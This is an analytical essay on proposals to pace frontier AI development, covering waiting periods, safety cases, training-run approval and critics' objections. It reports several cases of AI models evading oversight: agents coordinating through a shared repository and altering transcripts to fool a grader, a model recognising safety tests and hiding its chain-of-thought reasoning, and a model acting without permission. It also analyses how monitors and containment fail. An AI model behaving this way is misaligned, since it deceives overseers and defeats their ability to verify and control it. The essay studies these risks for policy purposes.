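A simple calculation shows how the wait limits speed. If a company needs b days to build a new model with the help of the current one, and has to wait w days before using each new model in this way, then

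generations per year = 365 ÷ (b + w)

If AI became good enough to build a successor in 30 days, a company could go through about 12 generations a year without a required wait, four with a 60-day wait and three with a 90-day wait. If building a model took 180 days, a 60-day wait would only reduce the number of generations a year from about 2.0 to 1.5. The rule would therefore slow the runaway process that Amodei fears much more than it would slow development that is already slow. However, it does not limit how much better each generation is, and the company can keep using its older models for research during the wait.

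Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve future models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may get longer. According to Mynavi News, the company will still use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. In the example above, a 14-day wait would allow about eight generations a year.

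Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has estimated the effect of both versions. In his group's model, a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. They also assume, generously, that the longer wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models.

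The exemption for safety research could also weaken the rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capability, and that nobody outside the company can check the dates. Under a law, an embedded evaluator could at least see which projects were using the new model.

### OpenAI's limits and safety cases

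Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day that Amodei published his principles. In it, OpenAI proposes limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, which can change as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. It also proposes that developers be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

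Altman and Brockman justify the limits by arguing that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Proof of alignment alone would then not be enough for permission, so in one respect they go further than Amodei. Their proposal is close to a ceiling, but one that would apply to capability and could rise.

The criterion for the first threshold would be monitorability, which *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Many models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer, and a monitor can catch cheating more easily if the model has written there that it intends to cheat. According to OpenAI, models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. To pass the first threshold, a developer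 would have to reverse that trend or find another way to monitor its model.

OpenAI would define the thresholds using perplexity alongside other evaluations, but it gives no number for any threshold or limit and names no enforcer. It says only that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. A company could therefore claim to be below the threshold, and nobody could overrule it.

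The company had been more specific in September about how to make training itself safe. Its guidelines for reinforcement learning, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes, have three parts:

- alignment training, in which developers avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks
- containment, in which they isolate the model and try to break the isolation themselves
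- monitoring, in which an automatic system pauses the run if it detects dangerous behaviour.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By November, it required one safety review before employees could use a model outside research and another before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

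These reviews are stricter than anything companies did in 2023, but OpenAI can change them. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A legal standard would remove that excuse, because the competitor would have to meet it too.

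### Thresholds for automated research

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would set thresholds for how far AI has taken over AI research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, proposes that the government specify in advance when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into work that makes further automation safer, or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

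They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so their immediate recommendations are measures they think would be worth having even if automated research never became dangerous, such as more transparency and more technical expertise in government. They point to the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

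The plan's advantage is that it keeps a company's staff and chips busy. A company that loses its licence loses money every day and will fight the decision, whereas one that has to shift its efforts can still earn money by serving customers. But incentives may not be enough if the forbidden research is worth more than the reward. The plan's authors also warn that it can work only if preparation starts now.

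| Proposal | What triggers a check | What the developer has to show | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | A planned frontier training run | That the run is acceptably safe | A regulator, by withholding approval |
| Amodei | The start of training or internal use, and capability thresholds | That it has assessed the risks and that safety matches capability | The government, by blocking |
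| OpenAI | Successive capability thresholds | Sufficient safeguards, starting with monitorability | Not stated |
| Fist and colleagues | Thresholds for automated AI research | None for permission, since companies shift resources instead | Nobody directly, since the government uses incentives |

### One training run under such rules

Suppose Congress has enacted Amodei's principles and added Belfield's pre-approval. A company wants to begin a run of 10²⁸ FLOP on 1 March, about twice as large as the growth trend implies the largest run will be at the end of 2026. The company gives notice and submits a risk assessment, which describes what it expects the model to be able to do, based on its last model and smaller experiments; how it will protect the weights; and when it will pause training to run tests.

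The safety case could follow the three parts of OpenAI's guidelines. The company would argue that its training tasks rarely reward cheating, that the model cannot leave its closed environment, and that monitors will catch it if it tries. It would support each claim with evidence, such as a review of the tasks, the results of having its best existing models attack the environment, and the share of planted misbehaviour that the monitors detected.

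With made-up numbers, suppose the model attempts something harmful in one task in 100, the environment fails to contain one attempt in 100, and the monitors miss one in 20. If the failures are independent, harm gets through in

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1/200,000

of the tasks. Over a million tasks, that is still about five escapes. The failures are probably not independent, either, since a model clever enough to find a hole in its environment may also be good at hiding from monitors. The regulator would have to ask how the company knew that one failure would not bring on the others.

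The regulator could approve the run on condition that the company pauses at agreed points for tests. It could delay the run if, for example, nobody has tested the monitors on tasks that last several days. Or it could refuse, and the company could then gather better evidence from smaller runs and apply again. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily in August, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it sought more evidence of alignment from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

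During the run, embedded evaluators watch whether the company does what it promised. Work stops if nobody can explain an alert. Since August, OpenAI's own rule has given its staff 30 minutes to confirm that a security alert is a false alarm before the process halts, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports.

Training finishes on 1 June, and the company submits another risk assessment before its employees use the model. Government testers find that the model has crossed a capability threshold. If its safeguards meet the standard for that level, employees can start using it, but the company can't use it to help improve its successors until 31 July at the earliest, or 30 August under the longer period. If the safeguards fall short, the government blocks the model. The regulator can ask for more tests, safeguards or post-training.

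A refusal at this late stage protects much less than one in March. The company has already spent the money, so it will press hard for approval. The weights also exist by then, and a thief could copy them. Officials therefore have to rely mainly on the decision before the run, although they know least about the model at that point.

### Who would judge the evidence

To decide whether to permit larger training runs, officials could create a new agency, use existing powers or leave the job to the industry. Existing powers have worked poorly. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) prefer an expert agency that enforces rules set by Congress. The best-known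 model for industry regulation is FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own standards body by early 2027.

An agency would have to hire people who can challenge the best-paid engineers in the world. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, has only $10 million, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussion. The speakers also worry about how heavily everyone relies on one nonprofit, METR, for trusted evaluations. Mowshowitz doubts that legally requiring risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to get around the rule. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and keeps another as its real policy.

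*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes the deeper objection that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Officials would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and they might favour some companies. Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval."

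If Westover is right about the science, an honest regulator would have to refuse every dangerous model, and the scheme would become a ban until the science improved. Supporters could accept that result, since Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. But a real regulator, with billions of dollars depending on the decision, might approve a weak case instead.

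Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, responds to the general objection that the science of AI risk is immature. He argues that a mature science could take decades, so companies should adopt imperfect practices early, find their flaws and revise them often. This works well for risks that first appear as small failures, but it is a poor guide to the decision that matters most to Scher and colleagues, because the first serious mistake there might leave no chance to correct it.

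Lifland agrees with much of Westover's criticism but still supports letting a regulator block training runs. He expects any procedure to produce disputed decisions, but thinks those would be better than trusting each company to weigh risks to the public against its own benefits. That seems mostly right, since a flawed regulator can make things worse than no regulator only if its approval makes companies or the public less cautious.

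Anthropic's lobbying has cast doubt on whether such a power would survive in a bill. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI said that the one federal bill the company had supported would have let the government block models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says he will make legislation on his five principles one of his top priorities.

### Tests that the model recognises

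A model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested could fool even a well-staffed agency. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised safety tests around half the time. It also wrote much less in its chain of thought when testers told it that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

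The effect on the evidence depends on which tests the model recognises as tests. Suppose it recognises a random half of them and always behaves well in those. Then only 150 of 300 clean results are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. By the 3/n rule of thumb, evaluators could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 2 per cent, instead of 1 per cent. They could make up the loss by running twice as many tests.

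The tests a model recognises are unlikely to be a random sample. An invented chance to take over a company's servers probably looks more like a test than a routine request does, so the model may recognise the tests that matter most. Evaluators would then learn nothing by running more of those tests.

Tests can still expose a bad model. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A failure is strong evidence because a model has no obvious reason to fake one. A pass is much weaker evidence, especially as models become better at recognising tests. A regulator could therefore reasonably refuse permission because of a failed test, even long after passes had become too unreliable to justify approval.

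OpenAI's September guidelines address part of the problem. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests, and block a model from proceeding if it does so too often. Automated graders also should not see the chain of thought during training, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its real intentions. A developer can add evidence that does not depend on fooling the model, such as records of how it behaved during months of real work. But these records cover only the situations that came up, and a model might behave differently when it had an opportunity it had never had before.

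### What evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators are supposed to fill some of these gaps. They can examine how a company trained a model and read its internal incident reports, so they do not have to judge the model only by its answers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they can check at the level of "nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims.

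According to Mowshowitz, the companies have not fully kept the promise to give evaluators employee-like access. He credits them for giving evaluators any access, and attributes the shortfall mostly to the need to protect trade secrets and to the cost and inconvenience of the arrangement. If Congress required access, companies would still have these concerns, but they would no longer decide alone which secrets justified refusing it. The law could also require evaluators to maintain confidentiality.

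Outside assessment has already produced information that a regulator could use. METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, and in November it published findings that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. An agency choosing between a 60-day and a 180-day wait would need figures like this from someone outside the company.

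Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, doubts that access would be enough once AI systems were rapidly building their successors, because even evaluators inside the company might not be able to tell whether the work was going safely. The waiting period partly addresses this by giving evaluators 60 to 90 days with a new model before it helps build the next one. Whether that is long enough depends on how different each model is from the last.

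### Whether pacing is too weak

Other critics say the rules would be inadequate even if they worked as intended. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said nothing Amodei proposes would prevent AI progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reports. Lifland objects that a two-month delay is small compared with the many years of slower development he thinks are needed to reduce the risk to a very low level. He thinks a slowdown that long would likely require an agreement with China.

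Westover thinks the checks would also come too late. He compares relying on them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes might work more slowly than expected. Long before a company builds a model that a regulator would refuse, somebody could steal the methods it has developed and use them without any safeguards. A rule based only on the danger of deploying a particular model would not account for this. Amodei's risk assessments include security and start before training, so the objection applies less to his version than to one based only on release.

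The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the resources companies put into making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a 15 per cent cap on the computing power used for capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. Officials could apply the cap without deciding whether any model was safe, but they would have to decide what counted as capability research. Leicht thinks companies could game such limits fairly easily. He would combine them with safety standards and speed limits, because each has different weaknesses.

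Amodei objects to a halt, and he also answers the charge that his plan is weak by saying that its five principles are a minimum. An agency could extend the 60 to 90 days substantially, and its power to block a model too capable for its safeguards has no time limit. In principle, a strict regulator could therefore slow development as much as it thought necessary, but the actual delay would depend on how high Congress set the thresholds and whether officials dared to use their power against some of the country's most valuable companies.

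The critics do not want Congress to reject the plan. Lifland supports the risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and calls the waiting period a good first step that should be longer. Legislation had largely stalled under the Republican Congress, but Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Any bill would still go to President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation.

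## The case against restricting training runs

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump both disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Among opponents who have explained their reasons more fully, some think restricting training runs would harm alignment itself. Others are willing to regulate AI companies, even strictly, but think training runs are the wrong thing to regulate. Both groups worry about the downsides of restrictions, and some critics doubt that the matter is urgent.

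### Why a pause might backfire

In September 2023, six months after the open letter, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate about pausing AI. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, by the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023), drew the most argument.

Belrose argued that developers need feedback because nobody builds a complex system correctly at the first attempt. They have to watch how it behaves, correct it and look again. The proposed pause would have limited alignment researchers to models no more powerful than GPT-4. Belrose found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being much better aligned than it already was, so researchers would have had little left to learn from it. She did not count jailbreaks as misalignment, because people can also trick a human assistant who sincerely wants to help.

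Belrose argued that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. She said this work achieved very little and may have misled the field, and that MIRI had since admitted its own efforts failed. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions, in which nobody could disprove a plausible but false idea by experiment. Work on large models, by contrast, had produced reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turned hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants. The technique also made the models more useful, which she took as a sign that a government could hardly stop capability research without stopping alignment research too.

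Belrose was also optimistic about existing methods. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, which no parent can do with a child's brain. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, takes account of everything the network computes. She thought training would almost surely weaken a model's secret plan to kill its users, because the plan would not help the model earn better ratings. She expected AI to improve gradually by default, so developers could use each well-tested generation to help align the next.

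Finally, she distinguishes an ideal pause from a realistic one, which would leave out some countries. The researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for laboratories in those countries, perhaps remotely. Illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, while law-abiding researchers waited for permission to do safety experiments. Companies would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so capability might jump when it ended.

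### Replies in the debate

Scott Alexander's survey of the debate, *Pause For Thought* (2023), records the main replies. Steven Byrnes and Rafael Harth questioned whether good behaviour was evidence of alignment. A model could say nice things to the people who have power over it and still have different goals from theirs. If so, Belrose's feedback loop would measure behaviour rather than alignment. Gradient descent can adjust every part of a network, but it changes only what affects the score, and two models with different goals can earn the same score in training.

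Daniel Filan disputed the history, pointing out that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Belrose had dismissed, described something like the direction alignment research later took. Alexander later concluded that Bostrom had some useful theory and a few good guesses about practice, but that most of the guesses now looked outdated. A bigger problem with the comparison is that researchers before 2020 had no capable models to study, whereas researchers during a pause would still have all the existing ones.

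David Manheim thought many opponents were attacking a different policy from the one supporters wanted. He proposed an agency that would examine frontier models for signs of danger and quickly approve small ones, and a pause could last just until that agency existed. Belrose's predictions that a pause would end haphazardly apply much less to this plan, though they would still apply if politicians adopted a cruder one.

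Other participants accepted Belrose's argument about feedback but concluded that a pause does the most good just before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers learn more from more capable models. Alexander calls this a "surgical pause". Its weakness is that people may not recognise the right moment. In 2023 the case for a surgical pause was an argument against pausing immediately, but that argument is weaker now that a model has hacked another company on its own.

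### How the predictions have fared

No government imposed the pause, so Belrose's claims about illegal laboratories and emigrating researchers remain untested. Her warning about loopholes looks sound. In 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says the model almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a vetoed Californian safety bill.

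The events of 2026 also support her point about feedback. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents passed messages through a software repository that their closed environments shared. They then altered the transcripts of their activities to trick the automated grader, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* recounts. Researchers with only GPT-4 would probably not have seen a large group of agents do this.

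The same events count against Belrose's optimism. Gradient descent weakens deception only when deception lowers the model's score, and tricking the grader raises it. Rodriguez reported that GPT-6 Astra can recognise safety tests, which makes good test results hard to trust, as Byrnes and Harth feared, though it does not prove that the model has hidden goals. The attack also came from a leading, law-abiding company, so the difference in care between legal and illegal laboratories may be smaller than Belrose supposed.

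Researchers' opinions have also shifted. According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), they sounded optimistic about alignment until shortly before news of the attack broke, and much less so afterwards. The author had favoured a pause but became warier of one after talking to a contributor to Anima Labs. Belrose cited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in support of gradual progress, but according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Christiano predicted in November 2026 that progress would soon be very rapid and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

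Belrose's argument was stronger against a pause at GPT-4 than it is against one now. In 2023, she could argue that researchers had little left to learn from the available models. Today's models misbehave in ways their developers have not managed to prevent, so researchers have plenty to study without training larger ones.

### Regulating companies instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan object to laws that apply only when a model has some property, such as a certain amount of training compute, because developers keep finding new ways to make models more capable. They would instead regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI, and they do not object to close government oversight. Ball has since worked in the White House science office and now works at OpenAI.

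Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. By their count, between five and ten American firms develop frontier systems. A covered company would be responsible for how it trains, tests, guards and uses all its models, and for matters that have little to do with any single model, such as vetting staff.

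Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time because a finished pill does not usually become more dangerous when something goes wrong at its manufacturer. But a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe financial product risky. An AI model is more like the financial product, since its safety depends on monitoring, defences against new attacks and the other systems around it.

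Critics of restricting training runs give several examples of risks that such a rule would miss. A foreign government might steal a secret training method from a careless company and use it to build a powerful model. A company might run hundreds of small models together, each below any compute threshold, or combine a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons with a weaker model that does. A company might also quietly abolish an internal safety committee.

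Officials would probably enforce such a law through continuous supervision. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* cites a proposal to let supervisors prohibit, delay, modify or undo the deployment of a model, to give companies a reason to listen to them. Another option is an industry body whose rules have the force of law. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in the summer of 2026. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that all frontier developers should have to obey such a body's rules. The article accepts that the industry might capture the body or be stifled by it, and relies on careful governance and a supervising agency to prevent both.

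### How this differs from rules on uses

Some critics of training limits would regulate how people use AI rather than how developers build it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject this too. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill Texas considered in 2025 that would have required developers and businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and similar matters. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the site's algorithm. This would have burdened many harmless users while doing little about deception, which can arise during training and is seldom detectable by users.

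A law could apply when a model proves dangerous, rather than when spending passes a threshold, but companies would then have a reason not to investigate whether their models are dangerous. Under a spending threshold, a company has the same duties whatever it finds.

The $1 billion trigger could also miss some developers that do large training runs. Going by Denain and Wu's figures, a developer that did one run a year of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the earlier example, would have a total research computing budget of between about $190 million and $2.1 billion. Even before counting salaries, its spending could be above or below $1 billion, and a more efficient competitor might stay below that amount for longer. Ball and Ramakrishnan intend the $1 billion only as an illustration, and a legislature could add a second test based on compute spending.

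They also take no position on how strict a company's duties should be. A law based on their proposal could require a company to get permission for each large training run, so the proposal conflicts less with Belfield's or Amodei's plans than it first appears. It is mainly a better way to decide which companies the law covers, and it gives no reason to leave those companies' training runs unrestricted.

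Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I.* (2026), an opinion piece, argues for leaving training runs unrestricted. It proposes that laboratories develop models as fast as they like and that regulators test the models before public release, as they do with drugs. Developers would keep getting new models to study, and customers would get some protection. But testing before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which involved an unreleased model.

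### Delayed benefits

Any restriction that works will delay some useful technology. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that people who worry about engineered viruses should also count the vaccines the same AI might help design. In *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Ball says AI could soon transform biomedicine and that every frontier company relies on increasingly capable AI for its safety work, including monitoring other AI systems. He thinks banning the use of AI to improve AI could therefore make the technology less safe.

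Neither essay estimates how many people would die because of a delay. For comparison, Alexander says that American drug approval keeps medicines mostly safe and effective, but that unnecessary delays have killed hundreds of thousands of people. He gives no source for the figure. If AI can produce cures quickly, a slow regulator could do similar harm.

Supporters reply that a limit on new models would leave existing ones available. Rodriguez argues that people have barely begun to use what today's models could do for science, medicine and the economy. This is a good answer to claims that all progress would stop, but existing models would not help patients whose cures depend on more capable ones, and nobody knows how many such cures there are.

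Alexander has tried to put a number on the danger of going without advanced AI. He gives about a 20 per cent chance that AI destroys the world. Without AI, he sees a better than even chance that within a century humanity dies out or sinks into severe social decline, for example through engineered diseases or failing institutions. If that second risk were 50 per cent and spread evenly over the century, a five-year pause would expose humanity to

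1 − 0.5^(5/100) ≈ 3.4 per cent

of it. Treating the two outcomes as equally bad, the pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI from 20 per cent to below about 16.6 per cent. The real cost is probably lower, since Alexander expects the other dangers to take generations to reach a crisis and some of them stop short of extinction. He himself thinks that short, well-designed pauses could help a lot.

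The same calculation gives about 13 per cent for a 20-year ban, so the length of the restriction matters a great deal. Lifland estimates that Amodei's waiting period would delay the automation of most white-collar work by only a few months.

Governments may also fail to end a pause on time. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett divides past moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that became lasting bans. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but the ban on nuclear tests above ground became permanent. Barnett thinks an indefinite AI pause would probably do more harm than good. A fixed end date would reduce that risk, but alignment researchers might not have finished their work by then.

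### Protection for established companies

Regulation can also protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. The American Conservative says that Dario Amodei's plan would create a cartel because only large companies could afford to comply, and start-ups would suffer. It also questions the independence of the evaluators. METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

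Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed to slow it. But Karpf thinks an unregulated race would produce the worst results. He objects to letting the industry police itself, and would have little reason to oppose strict rules made by Congress.

Supporters reply that the rules can exempt small companies. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's technology policy centre, CSET, notes that a high compute threshold would cover only models that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold would also exempt small companies.

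That protects a start-up while it is small. A challenger would still face the full burden as it caught up with the leaders, when competition would matter most to customers. A low ceiling on training could protect the leaders even more, because they could keep selling models that nobody else was allowed to match. None of these critics measures the size of the effect. Congress could reduce the effect by having the government choose and pay the evaluators, and by helping smaller developers pay for compliance.

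### Power for the state

A government that licenses training runs decides who may build a technology that almost every industry might use. An international ban would also require ways to force other countries to comply. Belrose opposed even a successful worldwide pause because she thought the global authority needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

Alexander considers the fear of tyranny silly. He expects a treaty to fail because countries would refuse to sign it or would ignore it, and because voters would rebel once it affected their own computers. Manheim adds that no such treaty has yet led to a world dictatorship. Both arguments suggest that tyranny is less likely, but Alexander's should worry supporters of a ban, since a treaty too weak to oppress anyone may also be too weak to stop a secret training run.

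Even without a treaty, governments can misuse power over AI at home. The Commerce Department temporarily restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential action less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. A statute with clear grounds for refusal and a right of appeal could therefore give companies more protection than they have now. But it would also give officials a permanent staff and more occasions to interfere.

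Quintin Pope, another participant in the 2023 debate, argued that AI centralises power by default, even without restrictions on training, because a ruler or company with loyal AI systems needs the cooperation of fewer people. He favoured rules that help small laboratories catch up and opposed those that concentrate AI in a few supposedly safer companies. Someone who shares his concern would judge a training rule by how many developers it leaves in the field.

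### Whether there is any hurry

All these drawbacks are harder to justify if dangerous AI is a long way off. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, Ramez Naam argues that AI is not about to enter runaway recursive self-improvement. He calculates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

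A simplified version shows what this means. Suppose that each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement r times as large. The total effect of the first improvement is then

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

as long as r is less than 1. If the feedback has to be five to ten times stronger to reach 1, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop adds only 11 to 25 per cent to the original improvement. At r = 1 or more, the total has no limit.

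Naam's best evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. Without human help, its models completed only 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. In the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at the same rate on METR's coding tasks of three hours, twelve times as long. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. He also notes that Anthropic's figures showed Claude assisting with or leading more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completing none autonomously.

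Other writers give more general reasons for doubt. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that philosophers who predict explosive self-improvement have not adequately supported their assumptions about growth. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports doubts that AI can learn most kinds of work as easily as it learns coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. According to Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last.

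Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up. Two months later, METR published contrary evidence after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on its benchmark index as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of it. On those figures, the models would have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as before if AI had not assisted.

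The result depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR gave their informal answers very little weight.

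Naam could not have seen much of this evidence in September. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that, apart from a jump with Mythos, the pace had not changed.

Ball thinks METR found an ordinary kind of progress, which he calls weak recursion, as when smiths used iron tools to make more iron or programmers use software to write software. He sees almost no evidence of strong recursion, which corresponds to Amodei's full form of recursive self-improvement. He also notes that Anthropic has greatly expanded the computing power it uses to run AI models in its research, which METR's finding about training compute does not cover. METR found that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers, though it saw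 signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

Naam may therefore still be right that AI cannot do research alone, but his claim that progress is not accelerating has become doubtful for at least one leading company. Even if he is right about both, the Hugging Face attack happened without runaway self-improvement. Slower progress would give governments more time to hire experts and write good rules, which is a reason to prefer careful regulation to an emergency ban.

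METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders can't easily check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A government that waited for proof of runaway progress before acting would need access to the redacted evidence.

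## Whether more time would produce better alignment

Any case for slowing AI to help solve alignment depends on researchers using the extra time well. Some opponents deny that they would. Supporters disagree about how much time researchers need, with estimates ranging from a year or two to several decades.

### The argument from time

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that before developers build each new generation of AI systems, somebody has to learn how to keep those systems safe. If a company builds systems capable enough to take control from people before that work is finished, finishing it later won't help.

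Researchers now have little time to fix problems between models, as OpenAI's rapid work on a successor to GPT-6 Astra showed. If they needed six months to understand and fix a new kind of failure, and a company finished a model every month, each fix would arrive six models late. A late fix may still work, because successive models often share a base and many behaviors. It is least likely to help with a failure that appears only with a new ability, as when OpenAI's agents began to coordinate in large groups.

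Carlsmith thinks opponents often avoid this logic. If they admit that only a slowdown would save humanity in some realistic scenarios, and still reject any slowdown, their plan for those scenarios is "to die". This is a little unfair to people who think a slowdown would make other scenarios worse, and he concedes this in a footnote.

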